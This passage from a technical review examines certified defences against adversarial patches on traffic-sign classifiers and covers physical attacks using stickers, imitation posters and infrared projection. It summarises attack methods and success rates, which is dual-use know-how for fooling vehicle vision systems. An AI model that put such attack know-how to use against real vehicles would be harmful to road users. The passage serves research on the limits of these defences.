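An alarm also leaves the car without a label. An attacker who only wants to disable sign recognition can choose a sticker that sets off the alarm every time, and a driverless vehicle has nobody to take over. Clean images can also cause alarms when a mask hides something the network needs to classify the sign. The survey criticizes three papers for not counting these false alarms as errors, which made their clean accuracy look better than it was.

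### Speed limits under the mask

Traffic signs are hard for masking defences because a small symbol in the middle often decides a sign's meaning. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on GTSRB, using two networks. The smaller, a "wide CNN" with five convolutional layers, takes crops of 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker gets a 5 by 5 patch, 2.4% of the image. The larger, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, takes crops of 128 by 128 pixels, with a 20 by 20 patch.

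PatchCleanser uses 36 masks for both networks, so a certificate requires 666 correct predictions. After normal training, the networks labelled 97.9% and 99.2% of the clean test images correctly, but PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% and 4.8%. It certified so few because masks over the centre of the image cause many errors. The wide CNN's error was about 3% with a single mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit images got a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike when a mask covers the digits.

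Based on the same figures, the alarm rule would be useless for this network. If a central mask causes an error on more than half of clean signs, and the network misreads only about 2% of them without a mask, roughly half of all clean signs would set off a false alarm.

Saxena and colleagues then retrained both networks with part of every training image hidden behind two of the defence's own masks. One mask came at random from the whole set, and half the time the other came from the 16 inner positions, so the network often had to classify a sign with its centre hidden. The researchers left the defence and its certification rule unchanged, and the proof still applies because it holds for any classifier. The table gives their results in percent. The "attacked" columns are for images with an adversarial patch.

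| Network | Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | Normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Wide CNN | With masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normally trained networks, the defence did slightly worse under attack than no defence. After training with masks, it helped, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. Compared with normal training, however, defended accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

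Saxena and colleagues computed each patch in 100 steps against the undefended network, at a random position, so the accuracies measured under attack are not worst cases. An attacker who took the masks into account might lower accuracy further, but no patch of the assumed size can push it below the certified value. For the retrained ResNet-50, accuracy on these images under the worst possible patches therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%.

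The work is a preprint, and its evidence is thin. It tested only 2,000 of the 12,630 available images, which alone makes the certified accuracy uncertain by about two percentage points either way. It trained each network once per method, so the variation between runs is unknown, and it inserted all patches digitally. Its normal training also included no covered images, whereas the original PatchCleanser trains its networks on pictures with random squares cut out. That simpler technique might have produced some of the improvement. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on everyday photographs with a different kind of training on covered images, though the gain on ImageNet was small, from 62.1% to 64.9%.

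None of these reservations affects the main finding about the digits, which follows from the certification rule. Suppose two images are identical except that one shows a 30 and the other an 80. If some pair of masks hides every pixel where they differ, the masked copies are identical and get the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of them, so however the network is trained, at most one of the two images can have a certificate for its correct label. Real photographs also differ in light, angle and background, but those differences don't reveal which number is under the mask.

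The rule is also stricter than the attack requires. The patch covers 25 pixels of the small crop, while two 9 by 9 masks can hide 162. Smaller masks would hide less, but the defence would need more of them. Masks of 7 by 7 pixels can start at most three pixels apart, so the defence needs 100 masks and 5,050 pairs. Masks of 5 by 5 pixels have to start at every pixel, which takes 784 masks and more than 300,000 pairs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, therefore treats the number of masks as a computing budget.

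### What the average hides

Certified accuracy is an average over all signs, and Saxena and colleagues do not break it down by class after retraining. Speed limits make up 651 of the 2,000 test images, or about a third. A defence that certified no speed limits could still reach 67%, so the reported 60.0% does not rule out a complete failure on them. Such a failure is unlikely, because retraining also removed the large errors under single central masks, but that result does not cover pairs of masks.

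Failing on every image of a rarer sign might barely change the average. With 43 classes, a defence that certified no images from a class of average size would lower the average by at most 2.3 percentage points, which is close to the sampling uncertainty.

A certificate also matters more for some classes than for others. A sticker that makes a car read a 30 limit as 120 is more dangerous than one that makes it confuse two warnings about the road surface. A useful report would give the certified accuracy and number of test images for each class, and list the masks and wrong labels responsible for the failures. Saxena and colleagues could compile this from the 666 predictions they already have for each image.

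### The cost of checking

The methods differ widely in how much computing they need. The next table compares them on CIFAR-10 with patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and scaled the patch to match. *CertMask* also used a modern network pretrained on ImageNet, so the defence alone does not explain the gap in accuracy.

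| Method | Work to certify one image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 784 interval calculations | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Voting over columns | 32 runs | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| BagCert | 1 run | 86% | 60% |
| PatchCleanser | 666 runs with 36 masks | 98.7% | 89.1% |

BagCert certified 10,000 images in 43 seconds on one graphics card, or about 4 milliseconds per image. Voting over columns took 28 seconds, and a version that uses square blocks took 788. PatchCleanser needs only 36 runs to return a label when the copies agree, but a deployment-time certificate would require all 666. Certifying a single sign at 30 pictures a second would therefore take about 20,000 runs a second. According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, the defences with the best results typically take 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended network, which may rule them out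 for a moving vehicle.

CertMask tries to reduce this computation by skipping the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that each possible patch lies fully under k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the program returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the masks that hide the patch. In any other disagreement, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser on the same kind of network.

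The four theorems in the paper prove that the masks cover every possible patch often enough, but guaranteeing that the vote picks the right label requires a further condition. Suppose six masks hide a sticker on a stop sign and those six copies are labelled "stop". If the sticker fails to change the label on one more copy, "stop" appears seven times. No label then appears exactly six times, so the majority label wins, perhaps "speed limit 80". A wrong label can also win if the attacker makes it appear exactly six times. For certified recovery, the correct label must either be the only one with exactly k votes (here, six) or win the majority when no label has exactly k. The vote counts on a clean image do not ensure this, because the attacker can influence the copies in which the patch is still visible.

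Agreement among the single-mask predictions on a clean image supports certified detection, by the argument given for the alarm rule. A plain majority vote would also be safe if every possible patch were hidden by more than half of the masks, but six-fold coverage falls far short of that. I would therefore not count the 75.5% as certified recovery until someone supplies the missing step.

CertMask's single round of masking does not guarantee fewer runs than PatchCleanser. Its runs grow in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grow with the square of that number, but the two methods can use different numbers. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide, and its formula for six-fold coverage gives at least 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser can cover the same patch with 36 masks that are 64 pixels wide, which makes 666 pairs. Smaller masks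 hide less of the picture, which probably explains part of CertMask's higher score.

### Changing the signs

If two signs differ only in a few central pixels, another remedy is to redesign them so they differ more. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, point out that official standards fix the appearance of traffic signs and a new standard could take neural networks into account. They kept the outer shape of each sign and used a program to choose the symbol inside and its colour.

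For each sign in turn, the program trained networks with several alternative symbols and kept the symbol that best withstood attacks. It then adjusted the colours step by step while it continued to train the network, moving each colour in the direction that reduced the error on attacked images. Colour mattered more than the choice of symbol.

Shua and colleagues tested seven kinds of sign, three prohibitions and four warnings, on synthetic images. Their attacker placed four square stickers, together covering about 5% of the image, where they would do the most damage. A network trained on rectangular patches using Wu and colleagues' method labelled 67.53% of the attacked images correctly with the existing sign designs and 83.86% with the new ones. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 95.81% to 97.11%. With the new designs, a smaller network's accuracy under attack rose from 45.28% to 69.86%.

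People could still read the new signs. In an online study with 108 participants, those who saw the standard designs identified 94% of the signs correctly, and those who saw the designs optimized against stickers identified 93%. The difference was not statistically significant. However, all participants had seen a legend of the signs beforehand, and none had to watch traffic at the same time.

Shua and colleagues tested the networks against one strong sticker attack, applied digitally, so their results are empirical and not certified. A redesign could in principle also help a masking defence, because colour differences between signs would be harder to hide with two masks if they covered a larger area. Shua and colleagues did not test this combination, and none of their seven signs was a speed limit.

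## When an attacked sign receives a certificate for the wrong label

A car has to compute its certificates on photographs of signs that someone may already have altered. Such a certificate can still establish the right label if the attacker stayed within the threat model and the defence would have classified the clean sign correctly.

### Running the guarantee backwards

Let x be the image the camera would have taken of the clean sign, and z the image it actually delivers. Norm limits and patches are symmetric threat models, because the distance from x to z equals the distance from z to x, and anyone who can turn x into z by repainting a region can turn z back into x by repainting the same region.

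If the attacker kept to the threat model, x therefore lies in A(z), and a sound certificate at z guarantees that

F(x) = F(z).

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits this use of a patch certificate to Maksym Yatsura and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 for systems that label every pixel of an image. The argument assumes that a deployed system receives only clean images and images with one patch of the permitted size.

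It also needs a symmetric threat model, meaning that if A(x) contains z, then A(z) contains x. Some threat models are not symmetric. A projector, for example, can only add light to a sign. If a designer lets A(x) contain only brighter versions of x, then A(z) does not contain the darker clean image, and a certificate at z does not cover it. The designer would have to certify against darkening as well.

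For certificates with a radius, the argument gives a number that anyone can check. Every image closer to x than R(x) has the label F(x), and every image closer to z than R(z) has the label F(z). If the two labels differ, no image can lie within both distances, so

R(x) + R(z) ≤ ‖z − x‖.

An attacker who wants a wrong label certified with a large radius has to change the image by at least that radius plus the certified radius of the clean image.

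The next three sections cover two of the three causes of mis-certification, changes outside the threat model and unsound computations. The third cause, a clean sign that the classifier misreads, is easier to overlook because it can lead to mis-certification even when the attacker stays within the threat model and the theorem holds.

### A 30 that becomes a 50

For example, a masking defence might apply 36 masks to a 30 km/h sign, and four of them cover the digits. The base classifier labels the sign "30" when it is unmasked and under the other 32 masks, but "50" under the four that cover the digits.

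PatchCleanser, the recovery defence with two rounds of masks, mislabels this sign even without an attack, although the base classifier alone would have labelled it correctly. The 36 copies don't all get the same label, so the program adds second masks to the four copies labelled "50". The digits stay hidden whichever second mask it adds, so those copies keep their label and the program returns "50".

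Now an attacker puts a patch over part of the digits, where one of the four central masks hides it completely. Under that mask the attacked sign is identical to the clean one, so the label is "50" whatever the patch contains. In the other 35 copies at least part of the patch stays visible, and the attacker looks for a pattern that makes the network label those "50" as well. A deployment-time certificate requires agreement under all 666 pairs of masks. Of those pairs, 36 include the mask that hides the patch, so they give "50" whatever pattern the attacker chooses. If the pattern also produces "50" under the other 630, the program issues a certificate for "50".

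| | Clean sign | Sign with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier, no mask | 30 | 50 |
| Copies with one mask | 32 labelled 30, four labelled 50 | 36 labelled 50 |
| Label from recovery | 50 | 50 |
| Deployment-time certificate | None | For 50 |
| Alarm from detection | Yes | No |

This agrees with the symmetry argument, since recovery returns "50" for both images. The patch leaves the defended label unchanged but turns an uncertified error into a certified one. A car that relied only on certified readings would therefore be cautious at the clean sign but act on the same wrong label at the attacked one.

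With the alarm rule, the clean sign sets off the alarm because its copies disagree, but the patched sign doesn't, so the car accepts "50" as an ordinary reading. The mask over the patch produces the same copy from both signs, so the clean sign also has a copy labelled "50". The lack of an alarm on the patched sign therefore shows only that the clean sign would have either been labelled "50" or raised an alarm. The car can't tell which, because it never sees the clean sign.

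### Silence is not a certificate

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows such a case from GTSRB, a 50 km/h sign that its network labels correctly. Many masked copies of the sign keep the label "50", but the rest get "100". A patched version and all its masked copies get the same wrong label, so a detection defence gives no warning. This can only happen if the copy whose mask hides the patch has the wrong label, here "100", so the car would read the sign as a 100 km/h limit.

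Such signs are common. The network labelled 97.5% of the GTSRB test signs correctly, but only 74.3% met the alarm rule's condition for certification against patches covering 2% of the image. Zhou and colleagues then ran a patch attack and found that some harmful version got through without an alarm for 6.8% to 18.8% of the signs, depending on patch size. With the 2% patch, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the signs that had at least one mislabelled copy. The attacks were digital and assumed full access to the network, but they show that an attacker can often find the pattern that the 30 km/h example requires.

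Detection defences also differ in which label their guarantee refers to. Some guarantee an alarm whenever the network gives a patched version of a certified image a label other than the true one. Others guarantee an alarm whenever the patched version's label differs from the one the network gave the clean image. The two guarantees are the same if the clean image was labelled correctly. But if the network labels a clean 30 km/h sign "50", with or without masks, the second kind of defence certifies the image because the predictions all agree. A patch that leaves the label at "50" may then raise no alarm, while a patch that changes it to the correct "30" is certain to raise one.

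Certifying the true label avoids this problem, but the older rules can do so only when the network assigns the true label to every masked copy of the image. Only one of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the network misclassified met this condition.

HiCert, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose in the same paper, certifies more images by using the network's confidence in each label, a number between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the network gives any masked copy a different label from the unmasked image, or the same label with confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean test image if the network's confidence is below that threshold for every masked copy it labels wrongly.

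The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. Suppose a patched version of a certified image gets a wrong label. If the copy under that mask has the true label, the disagreement raises the alarm. If the copy also has a wrong label, its confidence is below the threshold, because the mask makes it identical to the copy from the clean image. It then raises the alarm even if the two wrong labels match. In the 30 km/h example, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 would catch every harmful patch if the four central copies had the label "50" at a confidence of 0.6. If their confidence were 0.95, HiCert could not certify the sign.

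On GTSRB this raised certified accuracy from 74.3% to 91.7% at a threshold of 0.8, and to 96.6% at 0.9. It also caused many more false alarms. On ImageNet, the share of correctly labelled clean images that set off the alarm rose from 16.0% to 48.6% at a threshold of 0.8, and to 83.4% at 0.9. The paper's main tables don't include this share for GTSRB, but it can be worked out from their other results. A correctly labelled clean sign avoids a false alarm only if all its copies get the right label with sufficient confidence. An older defence, PatchGuard++, uses the same condition for certification, and it certified 54.1% of the signs at the same threshold. False alarms on correctly labelled signs must therefore have risen from about 24% to about 45%.

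Certified accuracy doesn't measure how often a defence raises alarms. With its threshold at the maximum, HiCert would raise an alarm for every image and could still certify every image. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety matters more than usefulness in critical applications, and suggest photographing the same object several times to reduce noisy warnings. But a driver who gets an alarm at nearly half of all signs would probably soon ignore the alarms, and an automated car would have to fall back on other information just as often.

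HiCert's certification rule uses the true label, so nobody can apply it to an image from a moving car. The car can use only the alarm. As before, the absence of an alarm means only that the clean sign would have received the same label or raised an alarm. It is also some statistical evidence that the label is right. Among clean ImageNet images that raised no alarm, 97.5% had the right label at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 91.3% under the older rule. These are observed frequencies on images that nobody had attacked.

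### Certifying an image that already has a patch

A deployment-time certificate would be most valuable on an attacked sign, but Zhou and colleagues prove in the MRCert paper that masking recovery cannot give one there. The car does not know the true label, so they replace it in PatchCleanser's rule with the base classifier's label for the unmasked image. The program then issues a certificate if every pair of masks leaves that label unchanged.

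Let x be a clean image that passes this check, and let z be the same image with a patch that changes the base classifier's label for the unmasked image. One mask hides the patch, so z with that mask is identical to x with the same mask and gets the old label. The check on z fails because it requires the new label under every mask. PatchCleanser's proof guarantees that it still returns the right label for z, but without a certificate the car can't distinguish this result from an unreliable one.

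Under the same rule, whenever the check passes, the certified label is the one that the base classifier gives the unmasked image. If a patch makes the base classifier mislabel a sign that it would otherwise have labelled correctly, any certificate issued is therefore for a wrong label, as with the patched 30 km/h sign. Even if the final prediction is correct despite such a patch, the rule cannot certify it.

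Voting defences don't have this problem. Suppose all 32 columns of a clean stop sign vote for "stop", and a sticker switches the votes of seven of the eight columns it touches to another label. The vote on the attacked image is then 25 to 7. The lead of 18 exceeds the 16 that column voting requires, so the program can certify "stop" with the sticker in place. The drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the voting defence labelled 71.4% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 81% for the masking defences.

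MRCert is meant to combine the accuracy of masking with certificates for attacked images. It returns the label of the unmasked image if no pair of masks changes it. Otherwise it looks for a copy of the image with one mask that keeps its label under any two further masks, and returns that label. It certifies the label if the copy also keeps it under any three further masks. The extra masks are necessary because A(z) contains every image that someone could make by adding another patch to z, so a certificate for an image that already has one patch must also hold against a second.

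Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. MRCert returned the right label and a certificate for 35.1% of the attacked pictures that fooled the base classifier, and for 24.8% when the patches were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the masking defence they used for comparison, did this for none of them at either size, as they had proved it must. With the smaller patch, though, PatchCURE returned the right label slightly more often across all pictures, for 67.6% compared with 62.4% for MRCert.

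MRCert's advance guarantee covers fewer pictures when patches are large. For 38.7% of clean pictures, it guarantees that every version with one 16-pixel patch gets the right label and a certificate. For 32-pixel patches, the share falls to 15.6%, because the label has to withstand four masks at once and larger patches need larger masks. MRCert's experiments did not include road signs. In the GTSRB test by Saxena and colleagues, PatchCleanser could not certify any speed limit sign after normal training, even though its certificate requires the label to withstand only two masks.

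Zhou and colleagues' score also omits the errors that matter most here, which are attacked images that receive a certificate for the wrong label. It counts only attacked images certified with the right label. A defence could therefore improve its score by issuing certificates more freely, and the resulting certified errors would go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong label when the defence misclassifies the clean image, and they cite this as a reason to want high clean accuracy.

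MRCert could make such an error on the 30 km/h sign even without an attack. Not all pairs of masks give "30", so the program looks for a mask whose copy keeps the same label under any further masks. Only the central masks qualify. They hide the digits, and the label stays at "50", so MRCert returns and certifies "50" for the clean sign. PatchCleanser's rule at least did not certify the clean sign.

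The proof is valid even though the label is wrong. A network may label a clean 30 sign "30" when the centre is visible and "50" when a mask hides the digits. It gives the same two labels for a 50 sign with a sticker that makes the network misread it as 30. A program that has only these labels cannot distinguish a mask that covers a sticker from one that covers the number itself. Any rule that accepts the masked copy's label for the sign with the sticker will also accept it for the clean 30.

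### Wrong labels with a large radius

Ghiasi and colleagues obtained certificates for wrong labels by altering images smoothly, a method they call the Shadow Attack. Against randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the version that could change the three colours separately produced a wrong label for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. A version restricted to shades of grey succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radius of the unaltered and attacked images.

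| Images | Noise σ | Radius, unaltered | Radius, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, the attacked images had much smaller radii. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

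The changes must be at least as large as the sum of the radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the two average radii add up to 1.12. If both averages cover the same images and the attack changed the label each time, the changes must have had an average L2 norm of at least 1.12. A change of 1.12 spread evenly over the 3,072 color values in an image shifts each value by about five brightness steps out of 255, so a change can leave the certified region and still be hard to see.

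Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation. With a limit of 8/255 per value, about 33% of the attacked images got a wrong label with a certificate, averaged over nine small networks, while only about 28% of the unaltered images got the right label with a certificate. At 2/255, the shares were about 46% and 42%. These numbers come from the paper's table of errors, but its text gives a conflicting figure of roughly 15% for certified attacks at the smaller limit. The results also do not separate out images that the networks misread before any attack, so some of the wrong certificates may not have needed a change larger than the limit.

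A later experiment by Vo and colleagues rules out that explanation. For each smoothed classifier and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. Their attack, GhostCert, concentrates the change in the parts of the picture that most affect the network's prediction. The attacker knew the network, its weights and the noise level. If the program computed the radii correctly, every certified error in this test must come from a change larger than the original picture's certified radius.

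The reported success rates cover limits of 2 to 10 on the L2 norm of the change. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused errors on nearly 100% of the pictures, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker demanded one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. These targeted rates are the better measure of certified errors because they count only pictures that received both the desired label and a certificate, whereas the earlier rates count any wrong label. DensePure, a defence that removes the noise with an image generator before classifying each copy, was more resistant at small limits. GhostCert's success rate against it ranged from 30% to 100%.

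Two of their examples give all the numbers needed for a check.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the clean image | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Radius of the attacked image | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Sum of the radii | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| Size of the change | 4 | 6 |

In both cases the change is more than twice the sum, which is consistent with the theorem. A unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, with a permitted error rate of 0.1%, gives a radius of exactly 1.23, so the attacked images had probably reached the highest radius the program could issue. A user who took the largest available radius as a sign of safety would have trusted these two images more than the clean ones.

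A change with an L2 norm of 4 can also be hard to see, because over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it amounts to an average shift of less than three brightness steps. Vo and colleagues asked people to compare attacked pictures from both methods, and between 58% and 74% of the choices favoured GhostCert's as the more natural. They state that their attack does not invalidate the certificates, but it does show that a change several times the size of the radius need not be visible, at least in a digital file. They did not print any images or test road signs.

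Some attacks that failed to obtain a certificate still prevented the system from giving a label. At σ = 0.5, with changes limited to a norm of 2, the smoothed single network abstained on 84% of the pictures that GhostCert had altered towards a chosen label. Abstaining avoids a certified error, but it would leave a car without a reading of the sign.

Certificates can also help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues used them to search for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong label. The clean image's certificate gives a minimum size for that change. Once the attacker has found an image with a wrong label, that image's certificate shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the clean one without losing the wrong label. Compared with similar attacks that did not use certificates, theirs found smaller changes 74% more often and reduced the median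 size by more than 10%. They conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares secret. Secrecy would only partly protect a car, since an attacker might be able to buy the same model and read the values from it.

### What a user can still conclude

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as Theorem 1 that a certificate's existence alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the image. They support this with the example of a classifier that gives every image the same label, not with a formal proof.

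Under the theorem, a certificate at z cannot by itself rule out a successful attack. The symmetry result is consistent with this because it rules out an attack only by also assuming that the attacker kept to the threat model and that the defence reads the clean sign correctly. No calculation on z can establish either assumption. Cullen and colleagues write that the prediction will stay constant if the attacker is known to respect the certified limit, but that it may still be wrong. Their constant classifier satisfies the symmetry result, since it gives every attacked sign the label it would have given the clean one, but that label is usually wrong.

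"Any information" is too strong if it includes statistical evidence. Certificates might be rarer or have smaller radii on attacked images than on clean ones, in which case a large radius would be evidence against an attack. Cullen and colleagues mention this possibility and call it a heuristic without theoretical backing. The Shadow Attack's smaller radii on ImageNet at high noise fit the heuristic, but its results on CIFAR-10 and GhostCert's two examples go against it. An attacker who aims for a certificate can remove this difference between attacked and clean images.

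What remains is a way to divide up the risk. If a certified label is wrong, at least one of the three causes of mis-certification must apply, so

P(wrong label | certificate) ≤ P(change outside the threat model | certificate) + P(clean sign misread | certificate) + P(unsound computation | certificate).

A sound certificate rules out one possibility on this list, that a change within the threat model turned a correct reading into a wrong one. This is useful to someone who would otherwise have to worry about every pattern that fits on a small sticker. The probability of a change outside the threat model depends on what attackers choose to do, so it cannot be determined from any set of test images.

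Testing can show how often clean signs are misread, but it has to cover the complete defence. In the 30 km/h example, the base classifier read the clean sign correctly, and the masks introduced the error. In the GTSRB test by Saxena and colleagues, their retrained ResNet-50 misread 2.1% of clean signs on its own and 6.3% inside PatchCleanser. If the computation is sound, a single patch of the permitted size could produce a certified error only on the 6.3% of test signs that the complete defence misread when clean. This percentage does not apply directly to the road, because an attacker can look for signs that the defence misreads.

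## Stickers, posters and light outside the certified set

The usual patch certificate assumes that the attacker changes only one region, that this region fits inside a square of a stated size, that every pixel outside it keeps its value, and that the clean picture shows a real sign. Xiang and colleagues chose the single square for PatchCleanser partly to allow comparison with earlier defences, and they consider certification extremely hard even in this setting. Attackers have no reason to keep to this setting, and researchers have violated each of the four assumptions in attacks on physical signs. In each case, a valid certificate can come with a wrong label.

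### Several stickers and odd shapes

The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign break the first condition because they were in several separate places. A patch certificate covers such stickers only if one square of the permitted size encloses them all. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that most certified defences handle one patch covering about 2% of the image, while a physical attacker might use several.

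They also warn that a patch can grow in the image as the vehicle approaches, which is a problem for a defence that works on the whole camera frame. It matters less for a classifier that receives tightly cropped signs scaled to a fixed size, because the sticker and the sign grow together.

Long shapes break the size condition even if their area is small. For example, no 9 by 9 mask can hide a strip 24 pixels long and one pixel high. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an irregular patch that follows the edge of a sign, away from the symbol that drivers look at. If such a patch runs all the way round, the smallest square that contains it is as large as the sign. The attack assumed full access to four sign recognition networks. The paper also reports that printed patches still worked when photographed from various distances and angles.

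A designer can extend PatchCleanser's guarantee to some of these shapes, because the proof only requires that some mask hides each permitted region. On a 32 by 32 pixel crop, seven horizontal and seven vertical edge-to-edge bands, each five pixels wide, would hide any horizontal or vertical strip one pixel thick. Adding them to the 36 square masks gives 50 masks and 1,275 predictions, about twice the original 666. The larger drawback is that two neighbouring bands blank out ten full rows, nearly a third of the crop, and on a speed limit sign those rows may contain most of the digits. The bands would still not cover a strip stuck on at an angle.

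### Whole faces and imitation signs

Eykholt and colleagues fooled LISA-CNN in every image with posters that covered the entire stop sign. Enlarging the permitted patch to the whole face of the sign would not help, because the threat model would then also allow someone to cover a stop sign with a genuine speed limit sign. A classifier with a certificate for "stop" would have to answer "stop" for the speed limit sign too, so it could not be certified for the correct label on both signs. A person may still recognize a stop sign beneath an attacker's pattern, but a threat model defined only by which pixels may change allows both that poster and a real replacement, with no distinction between them.

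Other attacks don't need a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a detector identifies as a chosen sign. They printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles, with a camera configured like those in the Baidu Apollo driving system. The detector identified the posters as the intended sign in 83.3% of video frames overall. The table gives the percentages by light condition.

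| Sign imitated | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4 | 74.7 | 47.8 |
| Speed limit 5 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 96.6 |

Ma and colleagues had full access to this detector while designing the pictures. When filmed head-on in sunshine, the stop poster also fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames, and the posters fooled two production cars. Of 121 participants, only 21% thought an imitation showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But just 41% thought the pictures looked like something from daily life, so the posters might still attract attention.

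This attack breaks the last condition, that the clean picture shows a real sign. GTSRB has no label for "not a sign", so a classifier trained on it must give the poster one of 43 labels. If that label is "stop", a certificate guarantees that it would stay "stop" if a further patch were stuck onto the poster. The attack is closest to the cause of mis-certification in which a clean image is misread, since nobody has altered any sign. A defence that works on the whole camera frame could instead treat the poster as a patch on a street without a sign, but it would then need a guarantee that no patch can cause a false detection of a sign.

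Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that masking defences may be especially vulnerable to imitations. They generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. When the word "STOP" was missing, people recognized only 19% of the images as stop signs, while the detector recognized 82%. When the usual colour was missing, people recognized 28% and the detector 69%. A masking defence can certify a stop sign only if the network still recognizes it with parts covered. This favours networks that rely on features spread over the whole face, such as the red octagon, which a good imitation also has. The experiment did not test whether training with masks makes imitation easier.

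### Light across the sign

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns onto signs in near-infrared light. People cannot see this light, but many cameras register it. It changes pixels across the sign's whole face, which breaks the condition that only one small region changes.

They tested ten patterns for each of five goals, in a basement and in a car park. The camera stood 4 metres from the sign, or 7 metres when the goal was to hide it. They then drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away. The stationary columns give the percentage of patterns that worked, and the driving columns give the percentage of video frames in which they worked.

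| Goal | Indoors | Outdoors | At 10 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 100 | 90 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Higher speed limit | 100 | 80 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as speed limit | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any wrong label | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign not detected | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

The rows are hard to compare because Zimmer and colleagues picked one representative label change for each goal. Infrared light without a pattern left the sign correctly classified, so the pattern mattered.

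The attack needs a camera without an infrared filter and fairly dim surroundings. Both test sites had about 1,000 lux of ambient light, whereas Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine. In simulations on GTSRB, the success rate for lowering a speed limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux. The physical results therefore apply to night, dusk or deep shade, and they do not show that the attack would work on a bright day.

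Norm-bounded certificates at least allow a change to every pixel, but the change must be very small. If infrared light raised the red value by only 0.1 in half the pixels of a 32 by 32 crop, the L2 norm of the change would be

0.1 × √512 ≈ 2.3,

more than twice the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies.

Zimmer and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser cannot defend against their attack, but they did not test this. One of their reasons is that a mask over a speed limit makes the number ambiguous. This is a serious difficulty, but Saxena and colleagues' GTSRB results show that training with masks reduces it. Their other reason is decisive, because PatchCleanser needs a mask larger than the changed region, and a mask that hides the whole sign leaves nothing to classify.

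The same reasoning applies to visible projectors, shadows and reflections if they alter most of the sign's face. The infrared patterns caused an error on all 100 simulated stop signs, a result Zimmer and colleagues describe as on a par with an earlier visible-projector attack. A shadow or reflection that changes only pixels inside the permitted square still counts as a patch, so a certificate can cover it as it would a sticker.

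### The price of a second patch

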